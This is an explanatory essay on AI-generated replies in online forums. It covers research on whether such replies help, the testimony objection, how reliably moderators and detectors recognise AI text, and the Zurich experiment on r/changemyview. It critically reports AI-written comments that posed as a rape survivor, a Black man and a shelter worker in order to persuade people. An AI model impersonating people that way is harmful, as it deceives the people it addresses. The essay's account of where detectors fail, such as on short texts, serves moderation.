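The generic AI agents may have displaced some replies between students, who replied to each other 0.35 times per person in those threads, compared with 0.48 in the human-only threads. The agents with profiles had no such effect. The extra replies did not lead more people to come back, as between 55% and 58% posted a second time in every condition. With only three threads per condition, one lively thread could account for much of any difference. The threads were also about Thanksgiving, a familiar topic on which a friendly question is a good reply, whereas a member with a broken backup script needs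 more help than that. For example, when one student described a dog eating the holiday meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner.

Møller, Romero and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that AI tools made discussions seem worse (*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, 2025). They put 680 Americans into groups of five, which discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the rest had one of four GPT-4o tools: a chat assistant, feedback on drafts, ideas for starting a conversation, or ready-made replies.

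All four tools made comments longer and led to more "dislike" reactions. With the chat assistant, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups rated the comments they read as less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. The group with ready-made replies didn't give lower ratings, even though that tool most resembles a pasted answer. The model had instructions to make these replies sound informal, and users could choose among three, which may have weeded out the worst.

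Møller and colleagues also concluded that AI lowers the quality of later conversation, even among people who don't use it, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they adjusted for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, ratings of replies were significantly lower only in the conversation-starter groups, by about 0.3 points out of five. Suspicion of AI use may also have affected the ratings, since participants who had an AI tool were about three times as likely as the control group to think another member was using one.

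An AI comment can broaden a discussion if it adds something missing. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, that tested a bot in ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare. Three times in each discussion, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts and posted one that nobody had mentioned. In the first experiment, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 for groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented it, compared with 15.4 for groups without it. Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments.

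In most versions of the second experiment, participants felt that the discussion represented people's views less well when the bot took part. People had also prepared the bot's arguments in advance, so the model was mainly used to identify what the discussion was missing. Someone who pastes five generic bullet points into a thread hasn't checked what that thread is missing.

### Testimony

The LessWrong member TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on the quality of the text. The argument has four steps:

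1. When people share words, readers care mainly about the thinking that produced them.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it.
3. Such text therefore can't do the job in a conversation that a person's words do.
4. So people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that two identical comments can differ in usefulness depending on who wrote them, because readers ask the writer follow-up questions, remember whether the writer has been right before, and trace claims back to their source. If Bob says that Alice cheats and Carol says that Alice lies, David may think he has two witnesses unless he learns that both are repeating something they heard from Eve. Similarly, if three members recommend the same hard drive because they all pasted answers from the same model, readers may think that three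 people are speaking from experience when none of them is.

Several readers disputed the second step. They pointed out that models can look things up, run code and correct their own mistakes, so it seems wrong to say that models don't investigate. TsviBT replied that models lack the deeper processes by which people come up with new concepts. The case against pasting doesn't depend on who is right, because even if a model has a mind, its text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. One reader noted that a human ghostwriter would raise nearly the same problem, but ghostwriters cost too much for it to come up often.

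LessWrong's moderators used this narrower version when they tightened the site's rule on AI writing. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, they imagine asking a poster about a confident claim and being told that the poster didn't write that sentence and isn't so sure of it.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests this risk is real. They showed the paragraphs to 10,017 readers who didn't know which ones a model had written. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions than in their own. The least confident-sounding writers gained 18.3 points, while those who already sounded very sure gained only 2.6. Differences in how confident writers sounded therefore became a less useful clue for readers, and on a forum, a member who is guessing would sound more like one who has fixed the same fault ten times.

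The distortion was smaller when the writer had contributed more. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's level of agreement with a statement, and by about half as much when it reworked the writer's full paragraph. An AI-edited comment therefore seems to be better testimony than a generated one, though not as good as the original.

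The writers might not accept this objection. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Someone who reads a model's paragraph, agrees with all of it and is ready to defend it gives readers something close to testimony by posting it. The objection applies much more strongly to a member who pastes an answer about cron without knowing what cron is.

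### Redundancy

Gwern also points out that any reader can paste a comment into "the neighboring ChatGPT or Claude tab" and see the result. An asker who wanted a chatbot's answer could have got one before posting. By late 2026, many askers have probably already tried a chatbot and come to the forum because it didn't help.

People still ask questions on forums, which gives this some support. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* suggests that forums still have two advantages over a fluent chatbot: members may have faced the same problem themselves, and others can hold them responsible for their advice. A pasted AI answer offers neither. However, according to the same study, AI-written posts may inflate any count made after 2023, so the number of questions from people could have fallen somewhat even if the total did not.

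Chatbot answers can also repeat each other, so even if the first one pasted into a thread might contain something new, the second probably won't. Before the Thanksgiving experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had generic AI agents comment on 120 Reddit posts. The agents' comments on a post had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for people's comments on the same posts. Giving the agents different personal profiles reduced this only to 0.46.

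Not every asker can get the same answer, though. Some don't know which details to give a model, and others can't afford the best models. A forum reply is also public. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) notes that no community checks a private chatbot conversation or adds it to a searchable archive. A pasted answer that members test and correct could therefore help people for years. If nobody tests it, the archive keeps an unchecked answer from a model that will soon be out of date, and later visitors could get a better answer by asking a newer model.

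### Judging the content or its origin

Some members think all this overcomplicates the matter. In *Rule Change Discussion*, a debate on the forum The Motte, one of them argues that most AI posts are a problem because they are bad, and that a rule against bad posts is enough. The forum already told members to avoid low-effort participation. Moderators could use that rule against thousands of vacuous words a day, even if a person had typed them.

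*Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, an anonymous comment about Hacker News, adds that rejecting an argument because of its source is a fallacy. It argues that there is no principled reason to single out AI, since people already get help from spell-checkers, search engines and friends who proofread. The comment is a bulleted list that ends with a summary, and it reads as if a chatbot wrote it, possibly on purpose. If so, it is a test case for its own argument, because the point about the fallacy is just as strong coming from a model.

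This argument is strong because a rule about quality would cover the Sunday reply without anyone having to guess who wrote it. It would also allow good answers written with AI help, and moderators would have less reason to accuse innocent people of using AI.

One answer is that AI replies multiply the work of judging quality. An AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that people can post AI text very quickly, while moderators have to read all the way through to assess it. If checking a technical answer takes five minutes and making one takes ten seconds, a single poster can create half an hour of checking in a minute. Another member of The Motte objects even to good AI posts because they let one person fake a crowd or bury an opponent under more arguments than anyone could answer.

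But judging a reply's origin also takes time. The same AskHistorians moderator was complaining about having to work out whether a text was AI-generated, not whether it was right. A rule about origin saves work only when the origin is easy to establish, such as when the poster admits it or has left forty similar replies in an hour. A moderator can then remove the replies without checking every point in them.

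Another reason is that fluent writing makes bad content harder to spot. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 LinkedIn users a mixture of posts that people had written before 2020 and versions that a model had reworked. The participants could not tell them apart and were right 49% of the time. On average, the reworking had no detectable effect on how much they trusted a post. But they found posts more trustworthy and transparent when the model had been told to make them more exciting and add a new idea, even though nobody had checked that idea. The extra polish may explain this better than the added idea does. Either way, how honest a post seemed was a poor guide to whether its author had meant what it said. The finding may apply less to technical forums, where readers can at least try an answer.

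Readers respond less favourably to writing once they know AI was used. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In research summarised by *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but the preference dropped when they found out. People who want to judge comments by their content will call this prejudice, since the words hadn't changed, while those who accept the testimony argument will say the readers had learned something relevant. The experiments can't show who is right, because both sides expect the same result.

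A reader of TsviBT's essay compared two imaginary posts. One is a very long number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and anyone can check it by computer. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value, but the accounts would be worthless.

Most forum replies lie somewhere between these two. "Change `%w` to `%u`" is close to the number, because the asker can try it and see. "I've had this drive for three years and it has never failed" is close to the veterans' accounts. A rule against bad posts can't catch a false version of it, because the sentence reads the same whether or not the drive exists. So judging posts by their content works best on forums where members can test each other's answers, and worst where they trade recommendations, personal experience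 or support.

Posters could instead vouch for what they post. In the LessWrong discussion, the member Neel Nanda proposed using a label to show that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself. The moderator habryka replied that he didn't trust people to make that judgment correctly, and that even members with high karma often got it wrong. His claim rests on his experience as a moderator, but it is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' study, in which writers seldom edited the model's paragraphs yet disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme.

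### Which objections survive better models?

Lloyd and colleagues expected complaints about accuracy and prose to fade as models improved. One AskHistorians moderator they interviewed disagreed, and thought AI would remain unable to do history until it gained "a sense of truth, or at least coherence", though most AI replies are now coherent.

Better models also weaken the effort objection, because a reply that took ten seconds to write is more likely to be worth the time it takes to read. They weaken the crowding-out objection only for readers who want an answer, who lose little if the AI reply at the top is as good as the historian's would have been. The historian still has less reason to take part, and readers will miss that knowledge when somebody asks about an archive that no model has seen. On r/WritingPrompts, better models make the problem worse, because they give members a more tempting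 way to avoid practising.

The testimony objection should last longer, since a person who pastes an excellent answer still may not understand it. It could weaken somewhat if models posted under their own names. One LessWrong member proposed letting models do this and earn karma, so that readers could learn which ones to trust. But a member who copied a model's answer would still be no better able to defend it.

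Redundancy is the only objection that gets stronger as correct answers become easier to get from a chatbot. In 2023, a member who knew how to get a good answer out of ChatGPT was doing the asker a small favour. As more people can get the same answer themselves, pasting it adds less, even when it is right.

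## Can moderators recognise them by reading?

A rule against AI-generated replies depends on someone being able to identify them. Moderators can check a reply's text and the record of the account that posted it. Either can reveal a careless poster, but most readers are worse at judging the text than they think.

### Signs in the text

The reply to the Sunday question has most of the signs that moderators look for. It restates the question, uses matching bullets and stock phrases, and gives no specific details, such as a folder name.

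Another common sign is an error stated with complete confidence, such as telling the asker to use a setting that doesn't exist. In *Properly moderate AI generated spam posts*, one Roblox developer guesses that suspected AI replies are wrong about 70% of the time, and another has yet to see one that isn't "pure hallucination". These are complaints rather than counts, and they may overstate the error rate because askers have much less reason to complain about a correct AI reply.

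Volunteers who clean up AI text on Wikipedia keep a far longer list, *Signs of AI writing*, with examples from articles, drafts and comments. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* picks out phrases such as "it's important to note", connecting words such as "moreover", and summaries at the ends of sections. Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* mentions lists, emojis and em dashes, along with remarks from the chatbot to its user that the poster forgot to delete. A leftover remark is much better evidence than a dash, because people have little reason to type such a remark themselves.

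The volunteers also explain that AI text tends to lack specific details because models usually produce statements that are likely across many similar texts, so they often replace unusual facts with general statements. In their example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". On a forum, "the script looks for a folder named 0" becomes "verify your file paths".

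This sign has become harder to use because newer models can mention details from the thread. Biddulph (2026), in *What Is an AI Generated Blog Comment?*, reproduces four comments from his blog that he believes are AI-written. All four mention and praise details of what they are replying to, such as his analogy with the New York Knicks. The comments he accepts as genuine more often bring in something from elsewhere. For example, one reader describes driving from Vancouver to San Diego and says the Salton Sea, a lake in California, "looked like the end of the world".

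So moderators may do better to check whether a reply contains anything its poster couldn't have got from the thread. This is only a rough guide, since a model can invent personal details such as a road trip. Biddulph also had no confirmation that he was right. He knows some of his regular commenters, and he accepts one comment ending "Thanks for sharing!" that would look suspicious from a stranger.

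The Wikipedia volunteers warn that plenty of human writing has the features on their list, because models learned to write from people and people have begun to pick up models' habits. They add that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. Only the most objective signs justify deleting a page without discussion, and the volunteers tell editors not to rely too much on their own judgment. They also point out that the signs are not themselves the problem. If an editor removes the bold type but leaves an invented source, the article is no more accurate and the invention is harder to spot.

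### Signs in the account

An account's posting history can contain evidence that a single reply does not. Moderators can look for many long replies posted minutes apart, detailed answers on unrelated topics, a sudden change of style, and a failure to answer follow-up questions.

Timing is the easiest sign to check. Someone who posts five 300-word replies in ten minutes has averaged 150 words a minute, which would be fast for a professional typist copying a document. The poster also had to read five questions and think of five answers. Pasting from old notes could explain the speed, but not if each reply is about a different person's problem.

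Answering questions on a wide range of topics is weaker evidence of AI use, because many people know about unrelated subjects. It is stronger evidence if the answers are equally detailed on every topic and the member never mentions how they know. Silence after a follow-up question is also weak evidence by itself, because many people answer a question and never come back. A reply doesn't rule out AI use either, since the member can paste the follow-up into a chatbot too.

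Evidence from an account is usually stronger than evidence from a comment's style because innocent explanations for it are rarer. Suppose, using invented figures, that models wrote 20 of a forum's 1,000 comments. Tidy bullets and a cheerful closing line appear in 12 of those 20, but also in 98 of the 980 that people wrote, so a comment with these features has only an 11% chance of being AI-generated (12 in 110). Now suppose that 20 of the forum's 1,000 members paste AI answers. Six of them have at some point posted five long replies in ten minutes, and so has one of the other 980 members. A member with that record has an 86% chance of being someone who pastes AI answers (six in seven). The same reasoning holds whenever a sign is much rarer among innocent people than among guilty ones.

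Repetition of a stylistic habit adds little evidence of AI use. A person who likes tidy bullets will use them every time, so a moderator learns little more from forty bulleted comments by the same member than from the first few. A sudden change of style is better evidence because it rules out the possibility that the member has always written that way. But a member who starts using a model to correct their English will also change style overnight, so a moderator still can't tell from the change whether a comment is a pasted answer or the member's own writing edited by AI.

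The biggest limitation is that moderators need a history of posts from the account. A newcomer has none, and a long-standing member who pastes a single AI-generated answer leaves no pattern to find.

### How accurate are ordinary readers?

Researchers measure accuracy by showing people texts whose origin is known and counting the correct guesses. If half the texts are AI-generated, random guessing would be right about half the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions written by people or by a model. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, which used text from the older model GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

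The readers in the six experiments tended to rely on the same wrong clues. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, they took mentions of family life and informal language as signs of a human writer. When several forum readers agree that a comment "sounds human", they may therefore be making the same mistake.

Later studies mostly agree. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Only two of the studies' 24 estimates of how well people recognise AI text were reliably above chance.

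That count slightly understates how well readers do. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, not the number of judgments, so a small study could hardly ever show reliable detection. In one, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but two readers are too few for the result to count as reliable by this method. Still, the larger studies give little reason to think readers are reliable. In one, 565 people did no better than chance at judging whether social media accounts were bots.

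One of the two successes suggests that suspicion helps. Participants in a conversation study were right 85% of the time when they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time when they didn't, though only 21 people took part. A moderator working through reports has a similar warning, which a member reading a thread for pleasure lacks.

But a warning doesn't always help. In an experiment at the University of Notre Dame, people discussed politics with AI bots on Mastodon, a social network, in three rounds of four days each (Wampler, 2024). The participants knew that some accounts were bots, and after each round they tried to say which. They were wrong 58% of the time. This result and the study of 565 people suggest that looking at an account instead of a single comment doesn't help much if the account has a short history and the reader doesn't know what to look for.

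Research from 2026 has not found that practice with chatbots has made the general public any better at recognising AI-generated text. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people. Participants couldn't reliably tell the human articles from those written by any of the six models tested, including small ones. The LinkedIn users in Joos and colleagues' study did no better. Software has improved much faster, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the newest models can usually tell both who worded a text and whose ideas it contains.

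### Frequent users do far better

Some people are good at recognising AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five freelancers to judge 60 articles, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o. Each GPT-4o article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so the readers couldn't use the topic to tell them apart. The four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles on average, but also marked about 52% of the human articles as AI-generated. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, judged almost all the articles correctly.

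Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did well. In the first round, these five frequent users caught an average of 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly marked 3% to 4% of the human ones. They later judged another 240 articles, some by other models and some that the researchers had made harder to recognise. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one of the 300 articles, though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

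The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also mentioned how original an article was and whether its quotations sounded like real speech. They knew which words models overused, while the less experienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. Unlike the frequent users, the less experienced readers also thought that correct grammar pointed to a human writer, although the human writers made more mistakes.

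These results are encouraging for forums whose moderators use chatbots a lot, but a single moderator may not match them. The near-perfect score came from a panel of five, and individual frequent users varied widely. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, then only 17% when the articles came from o1-Pro, a newer model. That reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human writer, as readers did in the earlier experiments.

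Across all five rounds, frequent users each caught 87% of the AI articles on average and wrongly marked 5.6% of the human ones. Suppose a moderator with those rates reads the 1,000 comments in the earlier example about detectors, 50 of which are AI-generated. The moderator would catch about 43 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 53 of the 950 human ones, so more than half of the marked comments would be human. One of the inexperienced readers would mark over 500 comments, and about 5% of those would be AI-generated, the same proportion as if they had marked comments at random.

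The panel didn't mistake any of the 150 human articles for AI-generated ones. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would mean 19 wrongly marked comments in the same example.

The study also tested articles, not comments. The human-written ones came from professionally edited American publications such as *National Geographic*, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. A reader has many chances to notice something odd in an article of several hundred words, but many forum replies are only a sentence or two long. However, a forum reader can check whether a reply answers the question above it, which nobody in these studies could do.

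Cost is another obstacle. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a panel's verdict cost $10. At that price, a forum with 10,000 comments a day would spend $100,000 a day to check them all. Comments would be quicker to read than articles, but not by enough to make this affordable. The researchers conclude that manual review can't keep up with forum moderation.

### Readers and models adapt to each other

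The frequent users seem to have learned from exposure alone, and forum members may learn the same way. On Hacker News in March 2026, a member joked about training a model on the moderator dang's posts to rewrite other members' comments in his style. In reply, dang said he hoped the community would learn to spot the result after a while. He added that models train on people's writing, but "we're also all getting trained on it", so people and models are in a "pattern-matching race".

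He called this a guess, or perhaps a "desperate wish", and gave no figures. Russell and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that readers learn, but it also shows that what they learn can become outdated. The reader who failed on o1-Pro had done well on older models and had not been told that the clues no longer worked.

Lists of signs go out of date for the same reason. The Wikipedia volunteers now update theirs with the signs most common in new text. In October 2026 these included leftover formatting code and disclaimers about which sources were available, neither of which would help a moderator much in judging a forum comment.

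In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums, a community manager writes that AI text is getting "harder and harder" to spot. The manager's forum relies on volunteer moderators to find and remove it, work the manager describes as exhausting.

### The r/changemyview experiment

One of the r/changemyview moderators interviewed by Lloyd and colleagues expected AI to make trolling easier, but thought trolls there were not hard to spot. A later experiment on the same subreddit by University of Zurich researchers was a much harder test.

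When a reply on r/changemyview changes a member's mind, the member awards it a "delta". The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, they replied to 1,061 posts from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- The models saw only the post.
- The models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history.
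- A version of GPT-4o, trained on earlier comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

For each reply, the models wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the best. A researcher checked that draft for harmful content before it was posted.

The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, which looked nothing like the Sunday reply. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. In one, the writer falsely claims to be a male survivor of statutory rape, gives his age at the time, and describes his mixed feelings about it two decades later in long, chatty paragraphs. Another account posed as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third falsely claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A moderator looking for bullets, stock phrases and a lack of detail would have let all three through.

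Members liked the comments. Many of the posts were later deleted, but on the 478 that remained, 9% to 18% of the comments won a delta, depending on the condition, compared with about 3% of ordinary direct replies. The accounts also earned more than 10,000 karma.

The researchers write that members "never raised concerns" that the comments might be AI-generated, but some members may have had suspicions they kept to themselves. Logan MacGregor, now a moderator of the subreddit, said in the Community Signal podcast episode *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had picked out one of the accounts as a bot while he was still an ordinary member. He thought it was part of a foreign government's campaign, though its comments didn't fit that theory, and he never reported it.

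MacGregor doubts that a report would have made much difference. The subreddit gets tens of thousands of comments a day, and the moderators were already struggling with their queue. The experiment added about 14 a day, or roughly one comment in a thousand. Each of the 13 accounts posted about once a day on average, so a moderator who checked an account's timing would have found nothing unusual.

Reddit's own systems did better than its readers. The researchers disclosed 34 accounts, and according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, Reddit had removed 21 of them, leaving the 13. MacGregor recalls that Reddit blocked many of these before their comments appeared. The company seems to have caught them as fake accounts without knowing their purpose, since its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that Reddit learned of the experiment only afterwards. This somewhat supports using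 account evidence, but volunteer moderators can't see the signals that a company can, such as how an account was registered.

The moderators found out on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. They checked the list of accounts, asked for the ethics documents, and filed a complaint with the university, asking mainly for an apology and a promise not to publish. On 26 April they told the community. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a statement in which the researchers acknowledged breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling members would have made the study impossible.

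The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. After the announcement, Reddit suspended the remaining accounts, and Lee said the company was preparing "formal legal demands". The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and also promised not to publish. The moderators kept the researchers' names secret throughout, and MacGregor says he removed a death threat against them from the discussion.

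### Recognised replies are a biased sample

Moderators know about the Zurich comments only because the researchers disclosed them. Spammers and marketers have no reason to do the same. The AI replies that moderators remember are therefore the ones somebody recognised, which are likely to be cruder than the rest. "There has to be a lot that we're missing", the title of a study by Lloyd and colleagues, comes from a remark about this problem.

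The same bias affects arguments about quality. In reply to dang, the Hacker News member BeetleB, who uses a model to fix typing errors, argued that nobody notices careful uses of AI because they are "not noticeable by design". If so, obviously AI-written comments might be a small minority of all comments written or edited with a model. BeetleB could not measure this and was defending a personal habit, but the logic is sound, so "every AI reply I've seen was terrible" is weak evidence about AI replies in general.

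Trends are also hard to judge if readers recognise crude AI replies more easily than careful ones. Suppose they recognise 80% of crude replies and 5% of careful ones. In one month a forum receives 60 crude replies and 40 careful ones, and readers recognise 50 of the 100 (48 crude and 2 careful). A year later the forum receives 40 crude replies and 120 careful ones in a month, and readers recognise 38 of the 160 (32 crude and 6 careful). To moderators, the problem would appear to have shrunk by about a quarter, although the number of AI replies had grown by 60%.

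Moderators also usually don't find out when they miss an AI reply, though a real person whose comment they remove may complain. Experience therefore does little to correct moderators who overestimate their accuracy. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were overconfident too, rating their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average while doing little better than chance.

One remedy is to sample comments whether or not anyone has reported them, as La Cava and colleagues did when they ran their detector on Reddit comments. A detector also misses some kinds of AI text, so its count is biased too, but researchers can measure its misses by testing it on texts whose origin they know. They can't measure what moderators miss from a moderation log, because the log doesn't include AI replies that nobody recognised.

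## How reliable are automated detectors on forum comments?

The best commercial detectors recognise nearly all unedited AI text of a few hundred words and rarely flag human writing of the same length. They make more mistakes on short texts and on human writing that a model has edited, both of which are common on forums. Even a detector with a low error rate will flag many innocent people if it checks every comment on a forum where most members write their own.

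### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next token is. Many detectors apply the same process to a text that already exists:

1. A language model takes the start of the text and estimates the probability of every token that could come next.
2. The detector records the probability of the token that does come next.
3. It repeats this through the whole text and averages the results, normally as logarithms, into one score.
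4. If the score is above a threshold, meaning that the text is unusually predictable, the detector marks it as AI-generated.

Models favour likely words, so their text tends to be more predictable than people's. In the reply to the Sunday question, "helps" is very likely after "Hope this". In the useful answer, "0" is harder to predict because almost anything could follow "a folder named". Somebody has to choose a detector's threshold for flagging text, and a lower one catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

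The detector Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. GPTZero considers both how predictable a text is and how much that varies from one part to another, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

Detectors can mistake predictable human writing for AI output. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which models can predict because it was in their training data. Detectors might make the same mistake with a stock forum answer that people have posted thousands of times.

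### Training a classifier on paired texts

Emi and Spero, who both work at Pangram, use a classifier instead. This is a program that learns to sort texts from examples with known labels. Their 2024 report describes how they trained it:

1. They collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including reviews, books, and questions and answers.
2. For each document in a starting sample, they had a model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a 120-word, three-star restaurant review would be another 120-word, three-star review of that restaurant.
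3. They trained the classifier to tell the human documents from their mirrors. Because each pair matched, it couldn't succeed by learning that AI texts were longer or covered different subjects.
4. They ran the classifier on the rest of the human documents and picked out ones that it wrongly marked as AI-generated.
5. They made mirrors of those documents, added both to the training examples, and trained the classifier again. They repeated this until it stopped improving.

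The repetition mattered because most examples were too easy to improve the classifier. The company reports that the repetition reduced the false positive rate on human documents held back for testing from 2.29% to 0.02%, and from 2.52% to 0.009% for questions and answers, the category closest to forum replies.

A classifier can become less accurate when new models appear. Pangram reported in 2024 that it caught over 99% of the text from seven models it had not trained on, but in May 2026 it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. It released an update to fix this.

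### Why short comments are harder

A predictability score is an average, and an average of a few values varies more than an average of many. Seven heads in ten coin tosses is unsurprising, but 700 heads in a thousand is very unlikely. Similarly, a person can easily write ten predictable words in a row by chance, but is much less likely to write 200.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what happens when a detector uses the same threshold for texts of different lengths. Suppose that the threshold lies *z* standard deviations above the average human score for texts of *n*₀ tokens. For texts of *n* tokens, the false positive rate is then

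**false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *n*₀))**

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A 1% false positive rate needs a *z* of about 2.33. At half the original length, the threshold is only 1.64 standard deviations above the average and the rate rises to 5%. At a quarter of the length it reaches 12%.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, which was true of Binoculars in the tests. With a threshold set to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 16.7% of 50-token human passages and 29.4% of 10-token ones. A detector that used only average predictability flagged just 1% of the 10-token human passages, because short human texts scored as less predictable when the model had little context. But even with a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives at that length, it caught only 3.7% of the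 AI passages, fewer than flagging 5% at random would.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length keeps the false positive rate steady, but shorter passages still give a detector less evidence. With such thresholds, Binoculars detected 59% of 200-token AI passages, 29% of 100-token passages and 22% of 50-token passages. The low-effort reply to the Sunday question has 81 words, or roughly 100 tokens.

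Janga and Zhan used Wikipedia articles, news and product reviews, along with AI versions from two small models, so their exact figures may not apply to forums. The rate of false flags also varied with the kind of text. At one threshold, the average-predictability detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news passages of the same length.

Classifiers also need enough text. In Pangram's data, "delve" appears nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing, but Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, points out that anyone might use the word once. Masrour compares "a chance to delve into the", which came from ChatGPT, with "opportunity to delve into this", which Masrour wrote. Phrases this short give a person or a classifier little evidence of whether AI wrote them.

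Detectors also did worse on shorter texts in other tests. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested got worse as the researchers cut 300-word essays down towards 50 words. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly.

Detector makers set their minimums at different points:

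- **Pangram** required 50 words in May 2025 and 75 words for Emi, Thai and colleagues' *Pangram 3.1* (2026). Its newest version, Pangram 4, is not meant for texts under 50 words, according to Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*.
- **Originality.ai** requires 100 words on its website, according to its help page *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*. Customers who connect their own software can send texts of any length, but the company warns that accuracy is lower below 100 words.
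- **Winston AI** requires 500 characters, perhaps 80 to 90 words, and Winston AI recommends at least 300 words.
- **Quetext** considers 50 words too few for a reliable conclusion. Quetext's *Why do AI detectors struggle with short texts?* adds that most detectors recommend 250 to 300.

The low-effort Sunday reply is long enough for Pangram but too short for Originality.ai's website. The useful answer, at 42 words, is too short for both. La Cava and colleagues kept only long Reddit comments, partly because detection is unreliable on short texts.

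### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words and on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The table gives their results for text that models wrote without a human draft.

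| Text | Length | Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | under 50 words | Pangram | 98.5–100% | 1.9% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Amazon reviews | under 50 words | GPTZero | 87–99% | 3.0% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words on average | Pangram | 99.5–100% | 0.5% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words on average | GPTZero | 95–99.5% | 2.4% | Jabarian and Imas |
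| Peer reviews | about 350 words | Pangram | 98.3% | 0% | Saha and colleagues |
| Peer reviews | about 350 words | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1.0% | Saha and colleagues |
| Blogs, fiction and science | about 500 words | Pangram | 100% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Blogs, fiction and science | about 500 words | GPTZero | 99.3% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Blogs, fiction and science | about 500 words | Originality.ai | 99.7% | 3.8% | Epoch AI |

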